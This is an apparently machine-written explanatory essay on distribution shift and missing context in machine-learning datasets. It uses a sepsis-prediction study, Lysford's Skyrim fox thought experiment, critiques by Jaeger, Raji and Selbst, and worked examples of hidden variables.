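# Distribution shift and missing context: what datasets leave out of the world, and how models fail because of it

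## What a dataset keeps, and what distribution shift means

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind a model's training data and the one behind the cases it is used on. A distribution is an assumed pattern of probabilities, covering how likely each kind of case is and how likely each outcome is for that kind of case. Distribution shift matters because most current AI systems get their behaviour from data, and people then use them on cases that were not in that data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026), a survey of large AI models, gives the example of a model whose training text ends before 2023. It may give the footballer Lionel Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami.

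Datasets can differ from the world because time has passed, but also because every dataset keeps only some features of some cases. People choose what to keep, usually for reasonable practical reasons, and hospital records show these choices unusually clearly.

### How hospital stays become a table

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) tried to predict sepsis six hours before it begins. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. They used three open databases of intensive-care stays: MIMIC-IV from one American centre, eICU from many American hospitals, and HiRID from one Swiss centre. Together, the databases hold 216,536 stays, and patients developed sepsis in roughly 10,800 of them.

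The researchers included only adults. They also excluded anyone who had sepsis before reaching intensive care or developed it within six hours of arrival, because the model needs a stretch of earlier readings. This sensible exclusion leaves the table with no example of a patient who arrives already septic.

The researchers then represented each remaining stay as 48 hourly measurements (seven vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, urine output and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes) plus four fixed facts. They included a measurement only if all three databases had it, so a useful reading that the Swiss hospital never stored was left out. Staffing levels, care pathways and clinicians' notes are also absent. Where a laboratory value was missing, the researchers carried the last one forward or filled in an average, and added a column to flag the gap.

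The outcome column marks a stay as true if it met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine a suspected infection with failing organs, and the patient received antibiotics continuously for at least three days. Every other stay is marked false, whether the patient was bleeding heavily or nearly ready to go home. The label depends partly on what the doctors did, so a patient whose doctors stopped the antibiotics after two days is recorded as not having sepsis.

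Recording stops at day seven of the stay, so an infection on day nine is missing from the data. The databases also have end dates, and recording habits change over time. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a 2025 study of hospital monitoring, found a shift at one hospital when the number of two common blood tests performed there changed. An upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks for heart damage, produced no detectable shift at two others. It is not obvious in advance which changes in record-keeping will matter a good deal and which will hardly matter.

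### Training, the held-out test and independent draws

Write X for the recorded features and Y for the outcome. A model is a function f that turns X into a guess about Y, and training means searching for an f whose guesses on the collected cases are good on average. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two averages. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n cases in hand:

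R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L measures how bad a guess is. The true risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution, E[L(f(X), Y)], which nobody can compute because nobody has the whole distribution.

A model can achieve low empirical risk by memorising its training cases, so researchers hold some cases back and score the model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" the field depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, which are tests of this kind shared by many research groups, as the dominant way of evaluating models. The sepsis study used 80% of each database for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 10% for the held-out test.

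The held-out score deserves trust under one assumption, which statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Every case, past or future, must be a separate draw from the same distribution P(X, Y). "Independent" means that one draw carries no information about the next. Successive hours of a single patient's stay plainly fail this, so Tranchellini and colleagues kept each stay on one side of the split. "Identically distributed" means that tomorrow's patients come from the same P as yesterday's. (Whether there is such a thing as the true P is a separate dispute.)

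If the assumption holds, the test can estimate a model's error rate precisely, which helps explain why people came to rely on it. The MIMIC-IV test set has 6,343 stays. If a model gets 10% of that many independent cases wrong, the standard error of its estimated error rate is about 0.4 percentage points, and more test cases would reduce it further.

That precision, however, applies only to cases drawn from P. Suppose two models give the same answer for every adult and opposite answers for every child. They will get identical scores on any adults-only test set, no matter how large. But at a hospital where a fifth of the patients are children, their accuracy can differ by 20 percentage points.

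The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a more extreme example, in which the inputs keep exactly the same frequencies but every label flips, so that all the cats are now dogs. Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled inputs alone. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

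The same textbook describes a real case in which a startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy older men, so it asked university students to donate blood as the healthy group. A model could easily have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because the students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking as well as in health. Testing the model on a held-back tenth of the samples would not have exposed the problem, because that tenth would have contained students too.

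For sepsis, Tranchellini and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen septic case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-septic one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A convolutional neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, one of three designs they tried, scored 0.750 on held-out MIMIC-IV stays but 0.676 on the Swiss stays. The Swiss patients were apparently not harder to predict, because a network of the same design scored 0.748 on them after training on Swiss data, with fewer than half as many training stays. The American model lost about three tenths of its margin over chance on the Swiss stays, and its MIMIC-IV score did not indicate that this would happen. It still did well above chance, so a shift can make a model much less accurate without making it useless.

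### Which part of the distribution moved

The joint distribution can be split up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the recorded features. The features seldom determine the outcome, since two patients with identical readings can fare differently. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes. The definitions below follow Yang and colleagues.

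| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | The unit starts to admit older patients, but any given set of readings carries the same risk of sepsis as before. |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Sepsis becomes more common, but septic patients have the same readings as before. |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | Nothing need stay the same | Staff begin to treat infections earlier, so the same readings lead to sepsis less often. |

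Medical statisticians use their own terms for much the same kinds of shift. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* refers to case-mix shift, event-rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift. Label shift is also called prior probability shift.

When a model is moved to a new dataset, it is rarely obvious which kind of shift has occurred. Between MIMIC-IV and the Swiss data, 18 of the 48 measurements differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum, so P(X) changed. The share of stays with sepsis was 5.2% in one and 6.3% in the other, so P(Y) changed as well. These differences don't show whether P(Y|X) changed, and Tranchellini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look into concept drift or differences in labelling. They do mention that band neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100%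 in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories report them differently. If so, the same number means different things in different hospitals, and what looks like a covariate shift is partly a concept shift.

It is easy to label a change as covariate shift when P(Y|X) has changed too. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside warning system, illustrates covariate shift with a specialist heart centre that receives patients with higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. In this example, the predicted risk goes up but the true rate of events does not. If each reading carried the same risk at both sites, more high readings would bring more events, so P(Y|X) must have changed too, unless the model was already wrong about such patients.

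Even afterwards, working out which shift took place often requires fresh outcomes from the new site. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) observes that nobody can know beforehand whether covariate shift, label shift or something in between has occurred, yet the estimates under the two assumptions "tend to differ conspicuously". Causal knowledge helps a little. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use the term covariate shift only for problems where the features cause the outcome, and prior probability shift only for problems where the outcome causes the features. They put medical diagnosis in the second group, since diseases cause symptoms. Predicting sepsis six hours ahead fits less neatly, because the early readings come before the illness the model has to predict.

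"Concept shift" is the least settled of the terms. Yang and colleagues use it for any change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues also require P(X) to stay the same where features cause the outcome. They did not name the case where both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, and in 2012 they considered it impossible to solve. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires P(X) to stay the same in every case. Tamang and colleagues (2025) allow P(X) to change, but they use "concept" or "semantic" shift mainly for new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead uses a new class as an example of label shift.

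The broad definition is more useful because a hospital's patient mix and treatments change at the same time. It also covers changes to the labelling rule alone. If the researchers dropped the three-day antibiotic rule, the labels of some stays would change from false to true, even though the patients and their readings stayed the same. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) calls this rule-induced concept shift. New classes are a separate problem and should have their own name.

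### Missing cases, missing features, missing categories

The sepsis table has no children and no data from hospitals too poor to take hourly measurements. Tranchellini and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply in such hospitals. These are coverage gaps, meaning kinds of case that somebody could have recorded in the same columns but that are absent or rare. When such patients arrive, P(X) changes. More rows with the same columns and labels can fill a coverage gap if they include the missing cases, but ten more years of adult stays would add no children.

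If a short-staffed night makes sepsis more likely and no column records staffing, the table is missing context, meaning a fact Z that affects the right answer but is not among the features. Extra rows let a model estimate P(Y|X) more exactly, but no number of them lets it estimate P(Y|X, Z). Clinicians' notes, a different kind of data, might supply some of Z.

Missing context can also cause concept shift. If the next hospital has more short-staffed nights, the same readings can carry a different risk there, even though the disease is the same. In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* described how a change in the hidden context changes the concept a model has to learn. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that removing features can break the property that defines covariate shift, an unchanged P(Y|X). Whether a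 move between two hospitals counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends in part on which columns the dataset keeps.

The third kind of omission is of categories. Many methods assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution, which Carpentries Incubator's *Distribution shift and OOD detection* (2024) calls the closed-world assumption. The assumption can fail, for example, when a case belongs to a category the model lacks. In an open world, cases, categories and causes can appear that the designer did not list. If a patient had a disease that no one had identified when the databases closed, the sepsis model would still assign a score between false and true, because it can produce no other output. Adding more rows with the same two labels would not help. Someone has to notice that the patient fits neither category and add a new one, but the table has no column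 for recording this.

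## The argument that no dataset contains enough of the world

Several writers have argued that some gaps would remain in any dataset, however large, and that models fail because of what the records leave out. On this view, better record-keeping could not fill every gap, though it seems able to fill those in the sepsis table. The writers come from statistics, biology, law and computer science, and they disagree about what is missing and whether a machine could ever make up for it. Collin Lysford made a version of the argument in "Chasing the Treasure Fox" (2022), an essay on his blog Desystemize whose main example comes from a video game.

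### Foxes that run toward treasure

In *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, foxes run away when a player comes near. Players noticed that the foxes tended to run toward treasure, although no developer had programmed them to. This happens because the game's computer-controlled characters find their way using the navmesh, an invisible covering of triangles, and a frightened fox tries to put as many triangles as it can between itself and the player. Open wilderness needs only a few large triangles, while a camp or a ruin full of objects needs many small ones, so the fox heads for the camp or ruin. Designers usually leave treasure in such places to reward exploration.

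The game's code links the fox's movement to the triangles, and path-finding requires small triangles in detailed places. But detailed places contain treasure only because the designers usually put it there, and they could stop doing so at any time.

Lysford then imagines a naturalist who lives inside the game and studies the foxes. The naturalist loves treasure and heads for it 90% of the time, but sometimes stops to rest or repair a weapon. If the designers also maintain the link between detailed places and treasure 90% of the time, the foxes will head for treasure exactly as often as the naturalist does, and nobody could tell the two apart by counting sightings, however many they collected.

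The two cases differ in how one would explain the other 10%. If the naturalist walks past a chest, the reason is something about the naturalist or the chest, such as poor gear or a chest that looks worthless. If a fox runs somewhere without treasure, no detail about the fox will explain it, because the reason lies with a designer whom nobody in the game can see. Lysford concludes that the naturalist's link to treasure is stable and the fox's is fragile, even though the two have the same probability.

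This is a form of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Suppose one person believes that all apples are red or green, and another believes the same, except that apples will turn orange or purple when the earth's magnetic poles shift. Every apple so far fits both beliefs equally well. Lysford wants a way to tell which links deserve this worry, without trying to solve the problem in general.

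### Accounts of variation, and the turkey

He calls his answer an account of variation, meaning everything a person would have to attend to in order to explain all the ways a thing could turn out. It consists of the channels of information somebody watches and their understanding of what is possible given that information. For a power station, the account is the control panel plus the operator's training. A homeowner on the same grid has a worse account, in which the power stays on unless there is a big storm, and a moth at the homeowner's lamp has a worse one still. No account is complete, as even the control panel doesn't track meteors, but some are plainly better than others.

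Lysford uses the turkey problem, which he takes from the writer Nassim Taleb, to show how a bad account can mislead. A turkey records each day that the farmer feeds the flock. Its confidence grows daily and peaks just before the farmer slaughters them all for Thanksgiving. Suppose the turkey starts with no opinion and uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of record. After n days of being fed without a miss, it puts the probability of food tomorrow at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.7% after 300 days. The farmer has seen the same 300 feedings but isn't misled, because the farmer knows the turkeys are being raised for slaughter.

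Lysford makes his turkey a proud Bayesian, who revises probabilities as evidence comes in, but it fails less because of Bayesian methods than because it never considers that the feeding might stop. A turkey that had heard of Thanksgiving could compare "the farmer will always feed us" with "the farmer will feed us until late November". Both predict food every day until then, so 300 days of food would favour neither, and the turkey would stay as worried as it was at the start. But the second hypothesis has to come from somewhere other than the record of feedings, which is what Lysford means when he writes that probability theory depends on accounts of variation and doesn't generate them.

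### What a model of foxes could and could not learn

Lysford also examines the scaling hypothesis, a well-known claim about machine learning. As the writer Gwern Branwen describes it in a passage Lysford quotes, intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on an enormous scale, and networks get more intelligent as computing power grows. Lysford asks whether this would be true inside *Skyrim*, and answers that it depends on what someone wants the model to predict.

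He says that in territory the model already has data on, enough recorded paths would let it in effect recover the navmesh and predict every fox, even if its makers had never heard of a navmesh. He makes fun of imaginary fox lovers who insist that nature is too complex for this. But he assumes this result, and in a footnote he offers a few hundred dollars to support anyone who will try to work out the foxes' movements using only tools available in the game.

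Predicting where foxes will run is harder in a region that the developers add later, because a map of the old triangles doesn't cover it. The model has to learn that triangles are smaller around points of interest, and it can learn this only if its data include points of interest for both the old regions and the new one. Whether they do depends on the people who chose the columns. So a coverage gap (no foxes from the new region) becomes harmless if somebody has already supplied the right context.

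Then Lysford supposes that the head of the studio decides players no longer appreciate nature and has the developers move all the treasure into empty wilderness. The foxes still follow the mesh, which he admits the new chests would alter slightly, so they now run away from treasure. A model of fox movements would still be accurate, but anyone who used a fox's direction to predict where treasure is would be wrong. This is an unusually pure case of concept shift, much like the textbook example in which all the cats became dogs.

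Lysford doubts that adding the minutes of the studio's meetings to the training data would help. The minutes would improve a model's predictions of foxes only where they describe something that later appears in the terrain, and the model can infer the terrain more easily from the foxes themselves. It would therefore learn to use a memo about a major change only if similar memos had preceded similar changes.

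The game makes the problem look easier than it is, because every spot on the map belongs to exactly one triangle and "location" is an obvious column to record. Lysford gives a more typical example, in which someone has a model of how the fish in a river behave. A new factory upstream dumps illegal pollutants and bribes the water commission to report that the chemistry is unchanged, and the fish become erratic. Predicting this would have required data on building permits, the properties of chemicals cheaper than the ones the factory claims to use, and the credit card debt of an official named Dale. Few people would think to include Dale's debt in a dataset about fish. The dataset may include water chemistry, but the values recorded after the bribe would be false.

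Lysford argues that scale helps enormously within an existing way of recording the world but can't get beyond it. His evidence is a set of thought experiments, which show that two links can have the same observed frequency but differ completely in how easily they break. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't guarantee stability. The thought experiments don't show how many of the links that real models rely on are like the one in his fox example. He calls the essay a start and says he doesn't yet know exactly which kinds of reasoning need interaction with the world.

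### Small worlds and large worlds

The turkey went wrong because its list of possibilities was too short, and statisticians had a name for that situation long before machine learning became common. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised in 1972), laid down the theory of rational choice that most Bayesians use. In that theory a person lists the possible states of the world s, gives each one a probability p(s), and picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

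Σ p(s) u(a(s))

where u measures how good the result of the act would be in that state. New evidence moves probability around among the states on the list. A state that isn't on the list has no probability to begin with and can't acquire any.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his own theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term through two proverbs that Savage used. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice.

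A dataset fixes a small world of this sort. The columns of the sepsis table and its two labels are the list, and a patient with an unknown disease is a case the researchers hadn't planned for. But Savage restricted one theory of choice to small worlds, and he didn't conclude that nobody can learn in a large one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes models of learners who know that their picture of a situation is incomplete and can add new concepts as they learn. Savage's contrast counts against machines only if someone shows that machines can't do this.

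In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the philosopher of biology Jaeger (2023) tries to show that no dataset contains enough of the world. He extends Savage's distinction between large-world and small-world problems to organisms, which he places in a large world, and algorithms, which he places in a small one. On his account, an algorithm's world consists of its code, its formatted data and the computer it runs on. Every problem it could meet there has a defined starting state, a target state and a finite space of steps between them. Even a robot receives the physical world through sensors and encodings that people designed, so it has only one frame of reference and can't switch to another.

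An organism, in contrast, has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because of a regress. Searching for a solution requires first deciding which aspects of the situation are relevant, but that decision is itself a search that needs its own limits, and so on. He thinks organisms escape the regress because they build and maintain their own bodies and have to stay alive, so some things matter to them from the outset. A bacterium can tell food from poison without being given a target. He concludes that no amount of data or computing power, and no clever method, will give today's kind of system general intelligence, and that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

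Two steps in this argument seem weak. The first is the move from "people designed the inputs" to "nothing unlisted can happen to the system". People designed every column of the sepsis table, and the model can still meet a patient whom nobody anticipated. A deployed model has a small-world picture but works in the large world, which is why distribution shift is a problem. The second is the use of the bacterium as an example. Evolution equipped it to distinguish the chemicals its ancestors met, and a new poison that resembles food could presumably fool it, much as the farmer fooled the turkey. Jaeger grants that an organism's experience is always biased and partial. He doesn't show that being alive protects against errors of this type, though it may well matter for having goals of one's own.

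### A museum of everything, and a judge outside the frame

Other critics make narrower claims and support them with cases. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. After visiting rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper criticises the habit of treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability, above all ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a set of English-language tasks).

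Raji and colleagues look at how researchers assembled ImageNet and GLUE. The builders of ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database made for another purpose. An analysis of the 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India. Searching in Hindi would have produced quite different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices. The makers of GLUE gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them partly by licensing and file format. The resulting tasks don't test how context changes what a speaker means, and they mix the fairly self-contained rules of English with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

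Much of this describes coverage gaps, and more photographs from India would help a model recognise Indian weddings. Raji and colleagues still write that the answer to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". They object to what people infer from the score. A bigger benchmark is still somebody's selection, made for some purpose, so a high score supports claims about those tasks and not about vision or language in general. Raji and colleagues don't say that models must fail outside the museum. They want benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and for broader questions they recommend other methods, such as audits, adversarial tests and close study of a system's errors.

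*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens after a model produces its output. Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, a practice they call abstraction. The paper shows what this leaves out when courts use a score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The developers may guarantee that, at given thresholds, the tool treats racial groups equally to within some margin, but judges make the final decision and follow the tool's advice inconsistently.

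Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. The judge follows them, except that she detains a quarter of the people in the first group whom the tool would release. The actual release rates are then 45% and 60%, and testing the tool on court records of defendants would not have revealed the gap. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, and they propose modelling the judge's behaviour along with the defendant's. They warn that a system fitted this closely to one court won't transfer well to another, which conflicts with programmers' preference for reusable code.

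They also object to the vocabulary of distribution shift itself. Methods for moving a model between settings treat context only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, and Selbst and colleagues think this leaves too much out. For a fixed outcome Y, the objection looks too strong, because anything in the new court that makes defendants more or less likely to miss a hearing will change P(Y|X), whatever its social origin. But the notation cannot express whether Y is the right outcome. The tool predicts missed hearings, while justice depends on whom the court locks up and why. Similarly, firing somebody because of their race is illegal and firing them for another reason may be lawful, but a table of dismissals would show the same entry for both.

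The disagreements between these critics are easiest to see side by side.

| | What the records lack | Would more records of the same kind help? | Could a machine make up for the lack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysford (2022) | The causes that keep a link in place | Only if somebody has already chosen the right columns | Yes, if it can interact with the world |
| Jaeger | Relevance, which comes from being alive | No | Not with present kinds of computer |
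| Raji and colleagues | The tasks, places and viewpoints nobody selected | It enlarges the benchmark without making it general | They make no claim about this |
| Selbst and colleagues | The people and institutions around the model | No, the designers must widen the frame | In part, for one setting at a time |

### Can varied data reveal what each dataset leaves out?

Defenders of scale can answer that Lysford's model had data only on foxes, whereas developers train large language models on text about almost everything, including game studios, software patches and officials who take bribes. Such a model doesn't have to infer from data about fish that people falsify chemical tests, because many people have written about it. Its training target is also much broader than a fox's next move, so it can use meeting minutes that would be irrelevant to a fox model.

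This reply answers part of the argument. A model can learn from varied data what kinds of things might vary, which the farmer knew and the turkey didn't. It can't learn that Dale is in debt this year unless somebody recorded it and the model has access to the record. A language model might well suggest checking the water commission's figures when the fish start to behave oddly, but someone would still need to take a sample.

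The Platonic representation hypothesis gives a more theoretical reason to expect a lot from varied data. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024, after observing that as neural networks improve, those trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, increasingly agree on which things are similar. They suggest that pictures and text are both projections of a single underlying reality, and that capable models converge on a shared statistical model of it. In the game, fox paths, maps and players' diaries would be three projections of one world, and a model that had to fit all of them would probably find the points of interest even if nobody had labelled them.

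The hypothesis's proposers acknowledge that their mathematical argument holds strictly only when the projections lose no information, and Lysford's premise is that records always lose some. Combining datasets that each omit something different can restore much of what was lost, but how much it restores in practice has to be tested on newly collected data. If every dataset omits the same fact, such as a decision the studio hasn't made yet, convergence gives a very good model only of the game as it was before that decision.

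### People also see only part of the world

A different reply is that the argument proves too much, because people also work from partial records. If an incomplete view were enough to make a system unreliable, nobody could rely on doctors either. The naturalist in the game had no theory of designers and, like any model, would have failed to predict that the treasure would move. The big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always far larger than the agent learning about it, applies to people as much as to machines.

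Lysford accepts that the problem of induction applies to people too, but offers two differences between people and models. One is that evolution has tested human senses over billions of years, so the regularities they depend on, such as the behaviour of light, are about as safe as any. This is a fair point about eyesight, but it doesn't obviously apply to hospital records or river chemistry, where human expertise is recent.

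The second difference, that people can go back and look, matters more. A naturalist who has worked out the mesh can walk around and notice that the triangles crowd around ruins, whereas the model Lysford had in mind in 2022 could use only what its makers had already recorded. He compares this to the microscope, which lets people see tiny things from then on but can't help them find those things in old notes that never recorded them. New context therefore takes time to gather, and a learner can't gather it faster than the events it is watching unfold.

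People are also limited in what they can learn by going back to look. They need a reason to look, and years of feeding gave the turkey none. The fact must also already exist. Still, if going back to look is the main advantage people have, a machine could share it. In 2022, Lysford allowed that a machine able to interact with the world might one day produce better accounts of variation than people do, but he thought that training on vast stores of existing data would never achieve this.

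In March 2026 Lysford stated that obtaining new context had proved a smaller barrier than he had expected. He gave no measurements to support this judgement, but it concerns the premise on which his contrast between people and models depended. A model that can run a search, open a file or ask a question is no longer limited to the columns someone chose beforehand. The example of the fox and the naturalist still holds, because two links can have the same frequency but different stability, and a model that can look for more context must still detect when it needs to.

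### Weak, moderate and strong versions

People who say that data leave out the world may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weak version is that every dataset omits something. It assumes only that recording is finite and selective, and all the critics above accept it. Refuting it would take a dataset that omits nothing relevant to its task. Closed games such as chess come closest, because a full description of a position determines which moves are legal, although no dataset lists every position. Outside such games the weak version holds, but it implies very little, because an omission need not cause failure. The power station's operator can do the job even though the control panel leaves out meteors.

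The moderate version of the argument is that omissions cause failures that no one can detect from the data. For this to happen, an omitted fact or missing kind of case must affect the right answer. The training data must give no sign of its effect, perhaps because the fact never varied while people were recording, and it must then change when the model is in use. The held-out test must also share the omission. Selbst and colleagues argue for a version of this claim, as does Lysford in most of the essay.

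The university students in the blood test clearly show that such failures sometimes happen, so that part of the moderate version is already secure. It is still unclear how common and how large the failures are. The moderate version would be much weaker as a general warning if scores on held-out data reliably predicted scores in new places and later years, or if a method could flag the failures in advance by examining the training data alone.

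The strong version of the argument is that no system trained on data can overcome this. It adds the premise that the system either cannot obtain facts its training left out or could not recognise them as relevant if it had them. Lysford relied on the first claim for models that learn from a fixed store of data and never interact with anything, and his 2026 statement weakens it for systems that can fetch information as they work. Jaeger relies on the second and extends it to every algorithm on present kinds of computer. If "data" includes whatever a system reads or senses after training, the strong version may apply to people too, unless something like the biology Jaeger describes sets them apart.

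The strong version of the argument covers every system, so a single good counterexample would refute it. The system would have to face a situation that its training omitted, notice without a hint that some fact was missing, obtain that fact and correct its answer, and do so often enough to rule out luck. Jaeger could reply that people had built the search tool and set the goal, so the system had never left its small world. He and his opponents would then agree about what the machine can do, and no performance test could settle their remaining disagreement.

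## How a pattern outside the records looks like noise inside them

If a model is right 83% of the time, people usually attribute the other 17% to noise. Noise is variation that a given learner cannot predict from given features, so the same outcomes can be noise to one model and predictable to another that has an extra column of data or more computing power. An omitted fact can therefore determine many of the answers in a dataset that looks only slightly noisy.

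### A variable that nobody recorded

Suppose a company wants to predict whether parcels will arrive on time, and a large group of parcels have identical recorded features. Nobody records which of two depots each parcel goes through, a variable we'll call Z. Parcels that go through the main depot (Z = 0) arrive on time with probability 0.9, and parcels that go through the second depot (Z = 1) arrive on time with probability 0.2.

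In the training data, 10% of the parcels went through the second depot. Out of every 1,000 parcels, about 810 from the main depot and 20 from the second arrived on time. Without the depot column, a model's best option is to predict "on time" for all of them, which is right 83% of the time. The second depot accounts for 80 of the 170 late parcels, but the table shows only 1,000 identical rows with 170 late arrivals scattered among them.

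Then the company starts sending 60% of its parcels through the second depot. The share that arrives on time falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%, and so does the model's accuracy. If the company had recorded the depot, a model could have predicted "late" for every parcel from the second one.

| | Z = 1 in 10% of cases | Z = 1 in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "on time", without Z | 83% | 48% |
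| Best guess with Z | 89% | 84% |

Recording Z would have added six percentage points in the training data and 36 later. In this example the gain is always 0.6 times the share of cases with Z = 1, so it approaches zero as that share does. If the second depot had opened only after the records ended, a depot column would have held the same value in every row, and anyone cleaning the table would have deleted it.

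No one can foresee this from the old records, just as no count of sightings could distinguish Lysford's fox from his naturalist. Another company, with a single depot and parcels that each independently have an 83% chance of arriving on time, would have records that follow exactly the same probabilities. In the first company, P(Y|X) fell from 0.83 to 0.48, which is concept shift, although P(Y|X, Z) never changed. Only data collected later or elsewhere can show how often relationships in real data change this much.

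### Hidden contexts that last

The two companies are indistinguishable only because Z varies independently from one parcel to the next. If all the parcels in a given week went through the same depot, late arrivals would come in runs, and a learner given the parcels in order could detect them.

Widmer and Kubat designed their learning programs for this situation. They describe an earlier system of Kubat's that learned to move work between the computers in a cluster. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the mix of jobs it was running, but the system had access only to queue lengths. The mix of jobs was a hidden context that changed over time.

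In the main test, the program FLORA2 classified blocks by size, colour and shape. The correct rule was "small and red" for the first 40 examples, "green or circular" for the next 40, and "medium or large" for the last 40. FLORA2 learned only from a window of recent examples. It shortened the window by a fifth when its accuracy was below 70% and falling, or when its description of the rule became too complicated for the number of examples it covered. Its accuracy dropped sharply at each change and soon returned to nearly 100%. A learner can therefore adapt to changes in a hidden context without identifying it, although FLORA2 was given the correct answer immediately after every guess, which made this easier.

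Whether a hidden context looks like a pattern or like noise depends on how long it lasts. Widmer and Kubat cite Helmbold and Long's observation that no learner can track a right answer that switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. FLORA2 can use a hidden variable that stays the same for 40 cases, but the same variable would be noise if it changed with every case.

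Many real changes fall between these extremes. A measuring device that is starting to fail gives wrong readings occasionally at first and later most of the time, so the early part of the change looks like a slight increase in noise. Widmer and Kubat found it very hard to tell real changes from mislabelled examples. A program that reacts quickly to change also overreacts to bad labels, and making it ignore them delays its response to real changes. Even on clean data, a version of their program that stored old concepts for reuse usually saved four to seven when there were only three.

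### What shuffling the rows destroys

Suppose a factory makes 100 parts a day for 100 days, and on five of those days every part fails. The records hold 10,000 parts and 500 failures. If an analyst drops the date and shuffles the rows, the table shows only a 5% defect rate, and nothing about a part predicts whether it will fail. If the analyst keeps the date and groups the parts by day, the table shows that all 500 failures happened on the same five days.

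If parts failed independently at a rate of 5%, most days would have between one and nine bad parts, and on average fewer than one day in 100 would have none. The grouped table therefore rules out independent failures. Unlike the depot, this cause leaves clear evidence in the records, but only someone who keeps the date and groups by it will see it.

Ignoring the days also makes the estimates look far too precise. If the 10,000 parts were independent, the standard error of the defect rate would be about 0.2 percentage points. But the parts from any one day were either all good or all defective, so the factory has in effect only 100 observations, and the standard error is about 2.2 points.

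A held-out test can also mislead here. Suppose the analyst gives a model the date as a feature and holds back a random fifth of the parts. Parts from each bad day will almost certainly be on both sides of the split, so the model can score 100% on the held-out parts by memorising the five bad dates, which won't help it predict the next bad day. To detect this problem in advance, the analyst would have to hold back whole days, just as Tranchellini and colleagues kept each patient's stay on one side of their split.

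Grouping by day lets an inspector who tests the first part each morning know what to expect of the other 99. It does not identify the cause, which might be a bad batch of steel or a misaligned machine.

### Columns that predict nothing on their own

Even when a dataset contains all the right columns, each can look useless on its own. Let A and B be fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Y is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, because B is equally likely to be either value. A alone therefore doesn't help predict Y, and neither does B alone, but together they determine it. An analyst who kept only the columns that individually correlate with the outcome would discard both.

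If nobody had recorded B, Y would look like pure noise to every learner, and A would look irrelevant. If B later equaled 1 in 90% of cases, Y would usually be the opposite of A, so A would predict Y nine times out of ten.

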